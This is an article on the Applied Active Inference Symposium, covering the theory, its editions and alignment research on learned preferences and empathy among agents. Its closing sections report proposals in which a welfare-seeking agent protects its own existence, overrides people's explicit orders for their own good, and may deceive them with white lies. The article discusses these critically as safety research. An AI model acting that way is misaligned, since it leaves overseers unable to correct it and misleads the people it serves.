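# The Applied Active Inference Symposium and its sessions on agency and AI alignment

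## The Active Inference Institute and the theory it promotes

The Applied Active Inference Symposium is a free online meeting about active inference, a theory of perception and action that grew out of the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. The Active Inference Institute, a small American nonprofit, has run it every year since 2021. By its own account, the Active Inference Institute (2024) began in 2020 as a team interested in the theory. The team became the Active Inference Lab in 2021, registered as a nonprofit in Delaware in mid-2022 and gained 501(c)(3) status, the US tax exemption for charities, in 2024, when volunteers still did all the work. In its *January 2026 Newsletter* (2026), the Institute promises that all its activities and products are open source and free. Daniel Friedman, who studied insect behaviour as a postdoctoral researcher in California,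 hosted the first symposium. His speaker profile, KuppingerCole's *Daniel Friedman*, lists him as co-founder and president of the Institute. The Institute hopes that people will one day use the term "active inference" as widely as "machine learning", and the symposium's programmes reflect that breadth, covering robotics, software and industry, with a small part on AI safety.

### Perception as guesswork

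The Active Inference Institute introduces the theory to newcomers by comparing it to the game of Twenty Questions. Each answer narrows down what the hidden object could be, and a good player chooses each question based on what the answer would reveal. Active inference similarly describes an animal, a person or a robot as guessing at the hidden causes of what it senses and acting partly to improve those guesses.

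To play at all, the player needs some idea of which objects are likely and how each would answer. In active inference this is the generative model, an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write it as p(o, s) = p(o|s) p(s). Here s is a hidden state, o is an observation, p(s) is the probability of the state before anything comes in, and p(o|s) is the probability of the observation if the state holds. The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), so improbable observations score high. Working out p(o) exactly means summing over every possible hidden state, which is hopeless in a world of any size. The agent therefore keeps an approximate belief, q(s), and adjusts it to lower a quantity that it can compute, the variational free energy:

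F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is never negative. F is therefore an upper bound on surprise, and equals it only when q(s) equals p(s|o), the belief given by Bayes' rule. The agent can compute F without knowing p(s|o), because F also equals the average under q of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s), and the agent has both terms.

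Suppose someone in a windowless room thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, then hears a patter on the roof that has probability 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in dry weather. If the listener's belief stays at fifty-fifty, F is 1.20. If it moves to 90 percent rain, F falls to 0.69, which is the lowest value any belief can give and exactly equals the surprise of hearing the patter. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the theory to product design, points out that machine learning also uses this quantity, with its sign reversed, under the name "evidence lower bound".

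### The principle and its application

The free energy principle and active inference often appear together, and newcomers tend to treat them as one thing. Friedman asked Friston about the difference at the first symposium, in June 2021. Friston answered that the principle is "just a variational principle of least action" (edited transcript, published as Friston, Douglass and colleagues, 2021, *1st Applied Active Inference Symposium*). In mechanics, such a principle identifies the path a ball or a planet actually takes as the one, among all the paths one could draw, that makes a quantity called the action as small as possible (strictly, stationary). Friston's principle identifies the most likely paths of any system that stays distinct from its surroundings.

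In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) begin the derivation with an equation in which the states of the world change through a regular flow plus random noise. They then assume that the system keeps returning to certain characteristic states, as a human body keeps returning to about 37 degrees. The long-run probability of each state in such a system stays fixed, and the flow splits, apart from a correction term, into a part that circulates among equally probable states and a part that moves toward more probable, and hence less surprising, states.

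The theory defines a system's boundary as its Markov blanket, the set of states that separates the system from its surroundings and carries all influence between them. An animal's blanket is, roughly, its sense organs and muscles. Given the states of the blanket, the inside and the outside are statistically independent, so whatever the inside registers about the outside has come through the blanket. The internal states can therefore be interpreted mathematically as a belief about the outside, and their changes as a reduction of variational free energy. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* calls this an "as if" interpretation, in which a system that keeps its structure behaves as if it minimised free energy, whether or not anything inside it performs the calculation.

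Friston described active inference as "the application of the Free Energy Principle to a particular system". Anyone who applies it has to commit to a generative model of that system, and the model can be wrong. He also stressed that an agent infers the future consequences of its own actions. Variational free energy scores beliefs against observations already made, which he considered only half of the problem. An agent that acts also needs a score for observations it has not yet made, and this is the expected free energy (a name he was unsure about). Expected free energy also brings agency into the theory, if agency means a system's capacity to choose actions by modelling their consequences.

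### How an agent ranks its plans

A plan, which the literature calls a policy, is a sequence of actions. The agent gives each plan π a score, and lower is better:

G(π) = −E[ln p(o|C)] − expected information gain

E is the average over the outcomes o that the agent's model predicts under the plan, and ln is the natural logarithm. C is the set of parameters that determine what the agent wants. Its prior preferences, p(o|C), are a probability distribution that is high for outcomes it seeks and low for those it avoids. The expected information gain is how much the agent expects the plan's observations to change its beliefs about hidden states, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after and before the observations. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) calls the preference term pragmatic value and the expected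 information gain epistemic value.

Sajid and colleagues also write the score as the divergence of predicted from preferred outcomes plus the ambiguity of the observations, which is how uncertain an observation would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. The forms agree when the agent's beliefs are exact. However, the score's foundations are less settled than those of variational free energy. According to *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), the literature has no clear root definition from which the various formulations follow.

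An agent might have two plans. Plan A leads to a good outcome with probability 0.8 and a bad one otherwise, and provides no new information. Plan B leads to the good outcome with probability 0.7, but also reveals which of two answers the agent considered equally likely is correct, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. Constants common to both plans don't affect the comparison.

Suppose the agent's prior preferences are 0.9 for a good outcome and 0.1 for a bad one. A good outcome then scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and a bad one −ln 0.1 = 2.30, where lower is better. Plan A scores 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.54. Plan B scores 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 2.30 − 0.69 = 0.07, where the 0.69 is subtracted for what the agent expects to learn. The agent therefore picks B, even though B is less likely to succeed.

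If the preferences are sharpened to 0.9999 and 0.0001, the penalty for a bad outcome rises from 2.30 to 9.21, and the penalty for a good one is almost zero. Plan A then scores 1.84 and plan B 2.07, so the agent picks A. The agent's choice switches from B to A when the preferences favour good over bad by 1,024 to 1, because at that ratio the penalty from B's extra 0.1 probability of failure equals the value of the information it provides.

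The agent has the same odds of success, knowledge and preferred outcome in both cases. It behaves differently because someone specified a sharper preference distribution. An active inference agent's behavior therefore depends on who sets its preferences and how sharply they set them. This connects the theory to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. A designer who ranks the outcomes correctly can still get an agent that takes risks to gain information, or one that passes up useful information that is easy to get.

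Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, noted that researchers had hardly studied how to specify this distribution, and tested four ways of doing it. Their simulated agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one in four moves, without knowing at first where each move led. Some had "hard" preferences, with nearly all the probability on one square, and others had "soft" ones that spread it over squares near the goal. Half of the agents of each type also got a sequence of intermediate goals. Agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals did best, and all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. They also learned the least about the grid because they kept to a single route, whereas agents with only the final goal made more mistakes and found all six routes.

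A less expected result was that agents without intermediate goals sometimes rated plans they had rarely tried, including ones that missed the goal, above plans that reached it. The cause is how the agents measure risk, Torresan and colleagues' term for divergence from preferred outcomes. A vague prediction is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square is, so ignorance about a plan can make it look less risky than it is. Softer preferences reduced the effect, and the way the agents combined their plans into a single action kept most of the errors from showing. Results from a toy grid are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a realistic system, but the mechanism follows from the formula and does not depend on the grid's size.

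### Preferences and reward

Reinforcement learning, the usual framework for training machines to act, gives the agent a number called the reward and trains it to collect as much as possible over time. Active inference replaces reward with prior preferences. Sajid and colleagues argue that reward then becomes one more observation, which the agent may or may not prefer, so value belongs to the agent and not to its environment. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an active inference agent tries to match a distribution of preferred outcomes, so it spends time in each state in proportion to how strongly it prefers the outcomes there. Even without reward, it acts to gain information. In simulations by Sajid and colleagues of a small frozen-lake game, active inference agents kept exploring after the experimenters removed the reward, while simple reward learners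 using Q-learning did not. A Bayesian reinforcement learner behaved much like the active inference agents, however, so this kind of curiosity is not exclusive to active inference.

Active inference differs little from reinforcement learning on the point that matters most for alignment, which is how an agent's goals are specified. Sajid and colleagues concede that one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a prior preference, or the reverse. But they argue that active inference "bypasses" the difficulty of writing a good reward function, since an agent can learn its preferences from the outcomes it finds it can achieve. Torresan and colleagues say more bluntly that specifying the preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function", and that large applications often feed the agent the reward from a reinforcement learning environment.

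Torresan and colleagues have the stronger argument. A designer who fixes an agent's preferences can get them wrong, just as with a reward. If the agent forms them from its own experience, nobody has chosen them, and Sajid and colleagues themselves note that their agent can settle into a niche that looks, in reinforcement learning terms, like minimising reward. An agent that learned its preferences from people would be a different case, and several speakers at the symposium have taken that approach.

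### A theory or a way of describing things?

The main dispute about the free energy principle is whether it can be falsified. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a post that circulated among AI alignment researchers, calls it "an unfalsifiable tautology" and says its proponents accept this. The post objects to the grand theory that covers the whole brain, down to the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate, but not to narrower hypotheses about particular circuits, which might be true or false. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* goes further and accuses the theory's supporters of presenting unfalsifiability as a strength.

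The defenders accept the premise. At the symposium Friston described the principle as "neither right or wrong", and he and his colleagues compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball but provides what one needs to simulate the throw. They argue that testing starts when a researcher commits to a specific generative model of a person, an animal or a machine, because that model is a falsifiable theory. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) similarly distinguishes a mathematical theory with no specific empirical content from the mechanical theories that people build with it. In a related argument, the philosopher Mel Andrews holds in *The math is not the territory* (2021) that both admirers and critics had largely misjudged what sort of thing the principle is.

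A principle that cannot be refuted can still be better or worse than another. Beren Millidge, a researcher who has worked on the theory, argues this in *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) by inventing a "Principle of Prime Action", under which every particle moves so that its action is a prime number. With enough ingenuity, one can fit this principle to any trajectory, so no observation refutes it. Physicists would still prefer the principle of least action because it gives simple descriptions. By this standard, the free energy principle has to be justified by the simplicity of the models that people write with it.

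This reply answers the complaint that the principle is untestable, but it leaves active inference to be tested instead, and there the record is mixed. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that some researchers find its predictions too close to those of other theories to count as a test, and that attempts to distinguish it from its rivals are recent. The Active Inference Institute also blurs the line between principle and application. It describes active inference itself as treating all systems as agents, "from elementary particles to planetary ecosystems", which gives the supposedly testable theory the same unlimited scope as the principle. A theorem that holds for anything that persists also holds for dangerous machines, so evidence that a particular design is safe has to come from tests of its own model and preferences.

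Some of the most sharply worded criticism now comes from inside the field. Maxwell Ramstead, who co-founded the company Noumenal Labs and co-wrote *On Bayesian Mechanics*, spoke on the principle in September 2026. In his abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), he promises to show where the principle is useful, but grants that in some respects it "has yet to live up to the hype". He lists the roles people have claimed for it, including an empirical principle, a mathematical theory of every thing, a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness, and remarks that it is hard to see how all of these claims could be true at once.

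## The six editions from 2021 to 2026

The symposium began as a question session with one guest and had grown to three days of talks by 2024. Karl Friston was on the programme every year from 2021 to 2025.

| Edition | Date | Theme | Format | Main speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 21 June 2021 | Education, communication and tools | Online question-and-answer session in three parts | Karl Friston, Daniel Friedman |
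| 2nd | 31 July 2022 | Mostly robotics | Two online intervals of four hours each | Tim Schneider, Tim Verbelen, Wen-Hua Chen, Matt Brown, Adam Safron |
| 3rd | 22 August 2023 | "Enacting Ecosystems of Shared Intelligence" | Two livestreamed intervals | Friston, Inês Hipólito, Takuya Isomura, André Bastos, Sanjeev Namjoshi |
| 4th | 13–15 November 2024 | Bioregional modelling as a key focus | Three days of online talks, workshops and roundtables | Friston, Mahault Albarracin, Hipólito, Alex Kiefer, John Clippinger |
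| 5th | 12–14 November 2025 | "Industry" | Three days of livestreams, recorded talks and interactive sessions | Friston, Chris Fields, Denise Holt, Namjoshi, Maxwell Ramstead |
| 6th | 12–13 November 2026 (as announced in June) | None as of June 2026 | Online and free, with possible in-person events | None as of June 2026 |

### One-day meetings, 2021 to 2023

On 21 June 2021 the Active Inference Lab, as the Institute then called itself, questioned Friston for a little over two hours. Members had prepared the questions in their weekly meetings, and the session's three parts, each about 45 minutes long, matched the Lab's units for education, communication and tools. Friedman worried, among other things, about "research debt", the burden on newcomers to a young field when its terms and notation become disorganized. The education unit had already published a list of terms and was preparing a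 second version with translations into five languages. It wanted to turn the list into an ontology, a set of definitions linked by explicit logic, so that people could check whether a model has all the parts that active inference requires.

Friston defined the theory and its parent principle there, and also gave a good deal of advice on teaching. He recommended toy simulations because a small working model can "strip away the magic". He said that once the generative model fits the problem, off-the-shelf software can usually do the rest, and that some of the most creative applications come from people who don't wonder much about how the software works. That is encouraging for newcomers but a little worrying for anyone interested in safety, because an agent's choice of plan can flip when its designer merely sharpens its preferences, and a builder who takes the software as given may not see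 why. Friston and colleagues published the edited transcript in December 2021, with videos of all three parts.

The second edition looked much more like a conference. The programme, the Active Inference Institute's *2nd Applied Active Inference Symposium*, has nine talks and two roundtables in two intervals, starting at 4:00 and 16:00 UTC. Five of the nine titles mention robots. Tim Schneider spoke on robotic manipulation, Tim Verbelen on robots that model the world from pixels, and Matt Brown on controlling robots in real time through "embodied homeostatic feedback". Wen-Hua Chen spoke on dual control, in which a controller must steer towards its goal while probing its surroundings. Expected free energy expresses much the same trade-off. Adam Safron proposed a generalised version of simultaneous localisation and mapping as a common framework for natural and artificial intelligence. In the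 standard robotics version of this problem, a robot must map an unknown place while working out where it is on that map.

Two talks that day, Noor Sajid's "Learning agent preferences" and Ben White's "Artificial Empathy: Active Inference and Collective Intelligence", were more closely related to alignment. The rest of the programme was engineering and cognitive science.

Jean-François Cloutier presented a plan for a symbolic version of active inference that would run on Lego robots, and is in the line-up of every edition from then until 2025. The Active Inference Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes the work as ongoing. The robot's "mind" now consists of many small processes, which the system creates and terminates according to how much they contribute to the robot's survival. Cloutier reported that planning had needed many revisions, because every process contributes to plans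 while competing with others over priorities. The symposium gives Cloutier a place to report progress on a project that would struggle to produce a finished result for a journal each year.

The Active Inference Institute (2023) chose the theme "Enacting Ecosystems of Shared Intelligence" for 2023 and named nineteen speakers in a post on its Telegram channel. It again split the day into two livestreamed intervals and continued the discussion on Discord, a chat service. The talks were only loosely related to the theme. André Bastos presented recordings from several brain areas and layers in non-human primates. Fast gamma rhythms, at 40 to 100 Hz, were strongest in the upper layers of the cortex and accompanied incoming sensory signals. Slower alpha and beta rhythms, at 8 to 30 Hz, were strongest in the deep layers and accompanied top-down control. Bastos suggested that the brain uses the two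 rhythms as separate channels for sensory signals and predictions, and reported that their interplay breaks down under anaesthesia.

Inês Hipólito applied the free energy principle to the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their environment together regulate conditions on Earth. Keith Duggar compared active inference with the actor model, a way of writing software as independent units that pass messages to one another. Aswin Paul ran a practical session on pymdp, a Python package for simulating active inference agents. Nynke Boiten reviewed models of theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent believes and wants.

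Sanjeev Namjoshi described a textbook he was writing, with accompanying notebooks and simulations. At the 2021 meeting, Alex Vyatkin had said that the Lab perhaps began with the idea that active inference needed a textbook. Namjoshi's book came out in 2026, and a reading group at the Institute meets weekly to work through it.

Takuya Isomura's talk bears on the dispute over whether the free energy principle can be tested. Isomura argued that any neural network whose activity and connections minimise a shared cost can be interpreted as performing Bayesian inference. Isomura's group used that result to work backwards from networks of living neurons in a dish to the inference they appeared to perform, then checked whether the principle predicted how the networks would organise themselves. In the abstract, Isomura calls the outcome an experimental validation of the principle, which seems too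 generous. Isomura also notes that applying the principle to cells and synapses means committing to a particular theory of the process. The experiment could therefore have refuted the group's model of the neurons, but hardly the principle itself.

### Three-day meetings, from 2024

In 2024 the symposium moved to November and expanded to three days. In the Active Inference Institute's *Institute updates* (2024), the organisers promised more than 25 presenters and a key focus on bioregional modelling. A bioregion is an area defined by natural features, such as a river basin, rather than political borders.

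Friston opened the meeting with a keynote called "From Pixels to Planning: Scale-Free Active Inference", on renormalising generative models. Each layer of these models groups small patches of space and short stretches of time into larger blocks, which become the input to the next layer. Because every layer applies the same kind of grouping, a model that starts from pixels can represent whole events and plan in terms of them instead of single frames. The models are named after renormalisation, a technique in physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales.

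In *Exploring the Spatial Web Protocol*, Holt (2024) reported that the keynote covered uses from image compression to complex planning, and praised the approach for generalising across "diverse domains". Holt also gave a talk promoting these models as part of a decentralised form of AI, so the praise comes from an advocate. The keynote was based on a paper, however, which the Institute introduced in an earlier broadcast. It also planned two discussions with the paper's authors, one during the symposium.

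Several other talks that year concerned how systems hold up under strain. Mahault Albarracin spoke on "Sustainability Under Active Inference", Alex Kiefer on "Resilience From an Active Inference Perspective", and Hipólito on "Dysfunctional Markov Blankets: From Stuck States to Adaptive Perturbations". John Clippinger led an introductory workshop on applying the theory. A group from several organisations presented on a project called Biofirm. The recordings, including a roundtable from the third day, appeared in February 2025 as *Biofirm Development with First Principles First and the Active Inference Institute*.

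The Institute put the *Abstract Book for: 4th Applied Active Inference Symposium* (Kiefer, Tolchinsky and colleagues, 2024) online the day before the symposium opened. Its thirty contributors include Michael Walters and Rafael Kaufmann, who work on using free energy to measure the risk of AI systems.

The theme for 2025 was "Industry". The Active Inference Institute's *September 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reported that more than 20 presenters had already joined. After the event, the institute's *November 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reported more than 45 presenters and more than 30 hours of sessions, and the organisers called it their best symposium yet. The November newsletter gives no figure for how many people watched.

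*Abstract book for: 5th Applied Active Inference Symposium* (Safron, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) has 39 contributors, 14 of whom had also contributed to the 2024 book. Zohreh Rahmannejad, a co-organiser, described projects ranging from sustainability and urban planning to biologically plausible models of decision-making (Rahmannejad, 2025, *5th Applied Active Inference Symposium*). The Institute's own summary listed industrial uses, tool development, education, games, embodiment and philosophy. Neither description mentions AI alignment, though it may have come up in individual talks.

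The best-documented industrial use of active inference in the Institute's recent newsletters came from outside the symposium. Waymo, the self-driving car company, published a paper in *Nature Communications* with an active inference model of how human drivers avoid collisions. It also advertised for a senior safety researcher, preferably with experience in active inference, according to the Active Inference Institute's *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

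In that newsletter the Active Inference Institute also announced the sixth edition, for 12 to 14 November 2026. A month later it gave the dates as 12 and 13 November. The main events would again be online and free, with possible in-person events around the world. The Institute was looking for presenters and sponsors, and asked how to make this the "biggest and most impactful" symposium so far.

### How a talk gets onto the programme

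Anyone can propose a session. For 2025 the organisers sent an open call, the Active Inference Institute's *Call for Presentations and Workshops* (2025), to an academic mailing list. They asked for abstracts and proposals through an online form by 12 October, a month before the event. They asked industrial presenters to describe what had worked, what they had learned and what obstacles remained, and invited sessions on open-source tools and teaching.

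Presenters could submit a recorded video of 15 to 60 minutes or take a live slot of 30 to 90 minutes for a panel or group discussion. Workshops, tutorials and hackathons could last one to three hours, and the organisers expected them to produce open-source material. The call does not describe how proposals would be reviewed, beyond a request that they fit the themes. Sixteen people signed the call as co-organisers, and five of them are also on the list of presenters that Rahmannejad sent out.

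After each symposium, the videos stay on the Institute's YouTube channel, with timestamps for each session in 2025, and the abstracts remain available as a book. The Institute also keeps a public code repository for the symposium and offers to translate material where it can. Readers can easily find out what a speaker claimed, and can sometimes run the speaker's code. However, the symposium does not produce a volume of full papers that would let readers follow the methods and check the results.

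### Comparison with the International Workshop

The field has another annual meeting that does produce such a volume, the International Workshop on Active Inference. About 130 researchers from universities and companies met in Oxford for its fifth edition in September 2024. The organisers received 54 submissions and accepted 17 as full papers after double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Springer published the papers. Buckley, Cialfi and colleagues (2025) write in *Preface*, the volume's foreword, that the organisers also chose 33 contributions for posters. If the posters came from the same 54 submissions, the workshop rejected only four outright.

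The acceptance rate was similar a year later at the *6th International Workshop on Active Inference* (IWAI), held in Montreal in October 2025. According to the publisher's description, the proceedings contain 24 full papers from 76 submissions. IWAI chose foundations as the theme for its 2026 workshop in Madrid, while the symposium's most recent theme had been industry.

Many of the same people take part in both meetings. Friston gave a keynote at both in 2024. Verbelen and Sajid, who spoke at the 2022 symposium, co-wrote the Oxford preface, and Namjoshi taught a tutorial at the Oxford meeting. Albarracin, a speaker at the 2024 symposium, is the first named editor of the Montreal volume. Harshil Shah and Satyaki Maitra, interns at the Institute with a project on drone navigation, contributed to the 2025 symposium's abstract book and showed a poster at the Montreal workshop. They later took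 the project to the Regeneron science fair, a competition for pre-university students.

So a place on the symposium's programme is weak evidence of whether the work is good or bad. In a practical session in 2023, Paul taught a method that Friston and others had published in the journal *Neural Computation*. On the same day, Shanna Dobson presented "dark consciousness", which Dobson models as a "2-topos in p-adic time". The Institute's newsletters are similarly open, since members report their own progress through a form. In June 2026, one list of updates included both Waymo's journal article and a self-published framework featuring a "Will-Pacemaker singularity".

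A symposium talk is good evidence that someone is working on an idea, and of what that person believes it can do. Evidence that the idea works has to come from the paper, simulation or code behind the talk, if there is any. Peer review at the workshop is also limited, and reviewers of conference papers rarely rerun the simulations, but a full paper in its proceedings has at least had to persuade a reviewer who did not know who wrote it. A mistaken claim about AI safety can do more damage than one about Lego robots, yet symposium speakers who propose ways to make AI systems safer have not had to pass such a review to get their slot.

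## Alignment as learned preferences and shared models

The few symposium speakers who deal with AI alignment make their fullest arguments in papers. A designer who writes an agent's prior preferences by hand can get them wrong, so much of this work is about whether the agent could learn them from its own experience, from other agents or from the people it serves.

### Preferences learned from experience

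The Active Inference Institute's programme for 2022 lists Noor Sajid's talk "Learning agent preferences" without an abstract, but Sajid had already published on the subject. In a small simulation, Sajid and colleagues gave agents flat preferences and let them learn what to prefer from the outcomes they encountered. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) extended this to agents that work from images, using a method called Pepper.

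A Pepper agent first learns a generative model of its environment. The researchers then freeze the model so that only the preferences can change. The agent keeps a count for each kind of outcome, starting at one. During an episode it acts on its current preferences, and afterwards it adds what it observed to the counts. Each outcome's share of the total then becomes, roughly, the agent's preference for it.

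Suppose an agent can tell three kinds of tile apart, and in its first episode it sees a neutral tile seven times, a goal tile twice and a hole once. If each count starts at 1 and rises by one with each sighting, the counts become 8, 3 and 2, and the preferences go from a third each to 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. The agent now prefers neutral tiles only because they are common, and in the next episode it will favour plans that lead to them, which will raise their count further.

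In their experiments, Sajid and colleagues removed the reward signal from FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid of ice and tries to avoid the holes. Agents that learned preferences over types of tile tended towards the neutral tile, which covered most of the map, though some preferred a sub-goal tile. Agents that learned preferences over the states of their model settled into a small part of the lake if the map never changed, and became increasingly confident in that preference. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they returned to fixed habits and headed straight for one of two places, whatever the map looked like.

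In a three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there.

Preferences learned from experience can also drift when the experience changes. Sajid regards this flexibility as useful, and in an abstract for another talk, published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, presents learned preferences as a way to cope with volatile environments. The flexibility is less desirable in a system meant to keep to what people want. The counting rule does not distinguish outcomes people value from those that merely happen often, so if an assistant kept learning this way after release, its preferences would shift towards the outcomes it encountered most often.

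Sajid and colleagues write that without a reward, the designer loses "the only clear communication channel" for controlling the agent. They advise against using Pepper in autonomous vehicles unless someone supervises the learning and makes the preferences precise. Freezing the preferences after training would stop the drift but would also make permanent any mistake the agent had learned by then.

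An agent could learn from people instead of from its own habits. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) mentions work in which an agent learns its preferences from an expert. It also points out that the user and the system each have preferences, which may need to differ. For example, a teaching system has to choose well within a single session, but the benefit to the learner may show only after many. The system therefore needs some model of the user and can't just copy what the user appears to want at the moment.

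### From shared beliefs to shared goals

"Shared intelligence", the theme of the 2023 symposium, is also the central idea of *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from VERSES, an AI company in Los Angeles. Its argument starts from a definition of intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for a model of one's world. Most of what an agent has to model is other agents, which are also modelling it. An agent that wants a predictable world therefore has a reason to understand the agents around it and to be easy for them to understand.

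The next premise is that agents can pool their evidence. Friston and colleagues imagine someone locked in a large dark room, who feels a tail, then several legs and finally a trunk, and concludes that the room contains an elephant. Six people spread around the same animal would reach that conclusion much faster by calling out what they feel. This works only if they mean the same things by "trunk" and "leg", so agents need to share at least part of a generative model before they can use one another's beliefs. The white paper proposes a common language and protocol that would let machines exchange beliefs, and their uncertainty about them, with each other and with people.

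Friston and colleagues then argue that interaction brings agents' models closer together, since agents are easiest to predict when they are "singing from the same hymn sheet". They add that because preferences are part of the generative model, agents that come to share a model will also come to share goals. On this view, alignment depends on what the white paper calls sympathetic intelligence, the ability to take another agent's perspective and share enough of its model to coordinate. The paper's roadmap allowed two years for AI with this ability and eight for a shared intelligence that includes people.

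The elephant example is convincing as long as everyone in the room reports honestly. The step to shared goals is much weaker, because agents can agree on every part of the model that describes the world and still differ in the part that encodes what they want. Even identical preferences can conflict, because they are about what happens to the agent that has them. For example, two drivers with the same map may both want the last parking space.

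Friston and colleagues warn that a network of agents could settle into something like the relation between predators and prey, but they don't explain what would prevent this. They also warn that agents who prefer like-minded partners can form echo chambers, and say that a healthy network needs a variety of perspectives. They add that technical means alone cannot solve bias and unequal power.

Two symposium talks dealt with the skill that sympathetic intelligence requires. Ben White spoke on artificial empathy in 2022. In 2023, Nynke Boiten reviewed theory of mind and complained that researchers often leave out its recursive part, in which one agent has beliefs about what another agent believes about the first agent. Boiten proposed to study this recursion with an active inference model of the game matching pennies.

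In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Even if both players know the rules and agree on every fact about the game, no result suits them both. If one player shows heads 60 percent of the time, an opponent who wins by matching can notice this, show heads every time, and win 60 percent of the rounds. Better theory of mind is an advantage here, but only at the other player's expense.

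### Predicting a partner and caring about it

A group that includes several symposium presenters has tested whether understanding another agent is enough for cooperation. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had simulated agents play the prisoner's dilemma over and over. In each round both agents get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent scores each action by

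G = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

where G_self and G_other are the expected costs to itself and to its partner, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much it cares about the partner.

If p is the probability that the partner cooperates, then in a single round cooperation beats defection by 5λ − 1 − p. When λ is zero, this is negative for every p, so a purely selfish agent defects however well it predicts its partner. When λ is 0.6, it is positive for every p, so the agent cooperates even with a partner it knows will defect. The agent's prediction can change its choice only when λ is between 0.2 and 0.4.

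The simulation results largely matched what the arithmetic suggests. Pairs of selfish agents never cooperated, and pairs of selfish agents that also learned a detailed model of their partner still defected together in 96 percent of rounds. Pairs with λ at 0.6 cooperated in 95 percent of rounds. But when an agent with λ at 0.6 played a selfish one, it scored 4.99 points less per round than its partner, close to the maximum gap of 5. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the agent with λ at 0.6 predicted the defection almost perfectly but kept cooperating.

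This result is good evidence against the idea that shared understanding produces cooperation by itself. It is weaker evidence about active inference in particular, because the agents choose actions directly from the payoff table instead of using the theory's usual preference distribution. Albarracin and colleagues say that any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing it should give the same result. In their view, active inference adds a common unit in which an agent can trade off its own interests, its partner's interests and the value of new information.

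Planning ahead can make up for weak concern if the partner reciprocates. Against a partner that copied the agent's previous move, an agent with λ at 0.3 cooperated 47 percent of the time when it considered one round and 95 percent when it considered two. This partly restores the argument for shared intelligence, since people and machines that deal with each other repeatedly can often gain from cooperating.

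Caring about the other player doesn't help in matching pennies, because no outcome is good for both players. The partner's payoff is the negative of the agent's own, so the formula reduces to the agent's own payoff multiplied by 1 − 2λ. The agent plays to win when λ is below one half and to lose when λ is above it. Few dealings between people and AI systems are this purely opposed, but many involve some conflict of interest, as when a company's assistant advises a customer on what to buy.

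### Inferring what people want

Another approach, sketched in the paper *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), is to build an agent whose main goal is someone else's welfare. The paper was not a symposium session, but Friston, a regular speaker there, co-wrote it. The agent would infer a person's model of the world from what the person observes and does. Preferences are part of that model, so the agent would also learn what the person wants. Psychiatric researchers already do something similar when they look for the model that best explains a patient's choices. The inference is much easier if the agent can assume that the other is built like itself, but an AI system cannot safely assume this about people.

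Da Costa and colleagues measure a person's well-being by how well events fit the person's own model, so harm is, roughly, surprise. As an illustration they write Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, as an expected free energy:

G = D[predicted harm ‖ preferred harm] + ambiguity about harm

The preferred distribution assigns far more probability to low harm than to high harm. An agent that minimises the sum has a reason to avoid harmful plans and to find out what would count as harm, for instance by asking a person what a request means before carrying it out.

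If several people were involved, the agent would need a preferred distribution over harm to all of them at once. The simplest choice is to treat each person equally and independently, but Da Costa and colleagues call the decision ethical and social and do not try to settle it.

They call the resulting behaviour cautious, but Torresan and colleagues found that ignorance about a plan can make it look less risky than it is. An agent that badly misunderstood someone might therefore act when it ought to ask.

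Asimov's other two laws, obedience and self-preservation, would not need to be separate rules, because disobeying people surprises them, which counts as harm, and a robot that no longer exists can't prevent harm. But Da Costa and colleagues accept that such a robot would override explicit orders whenever it judged that doing so would be better for the person, and they suggest limiting its powers until it understands people well enough. That is sensible, but it leaves open the hard question of how to tell when it does. A machine that has learned both to protect itself and to overrule people for their own good is difficult to correct if its idea of their good is wrong.

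A model of what people want is also useful for manipulating them. Da Costa and colleagues say that empathy, in the sense of modelling another's mind, does not guarantee benevolence, and that even a benevolent agent might deceive someone for their own good, as people do with white lies. Albarracin and colleagues make a similar point about agents that predict others well but care little about them. They say their results demonstrate this risk directly, but the results don't quite show that, because the selfish agents that learned a model of their partner took exactly as much from the empathic agent as those that did not. The game had only two moves and no conversation, which left very little room for manipulation. The experiment therefore shows that selfish agents exploit caring ones, but not how much a better model would help them do so.

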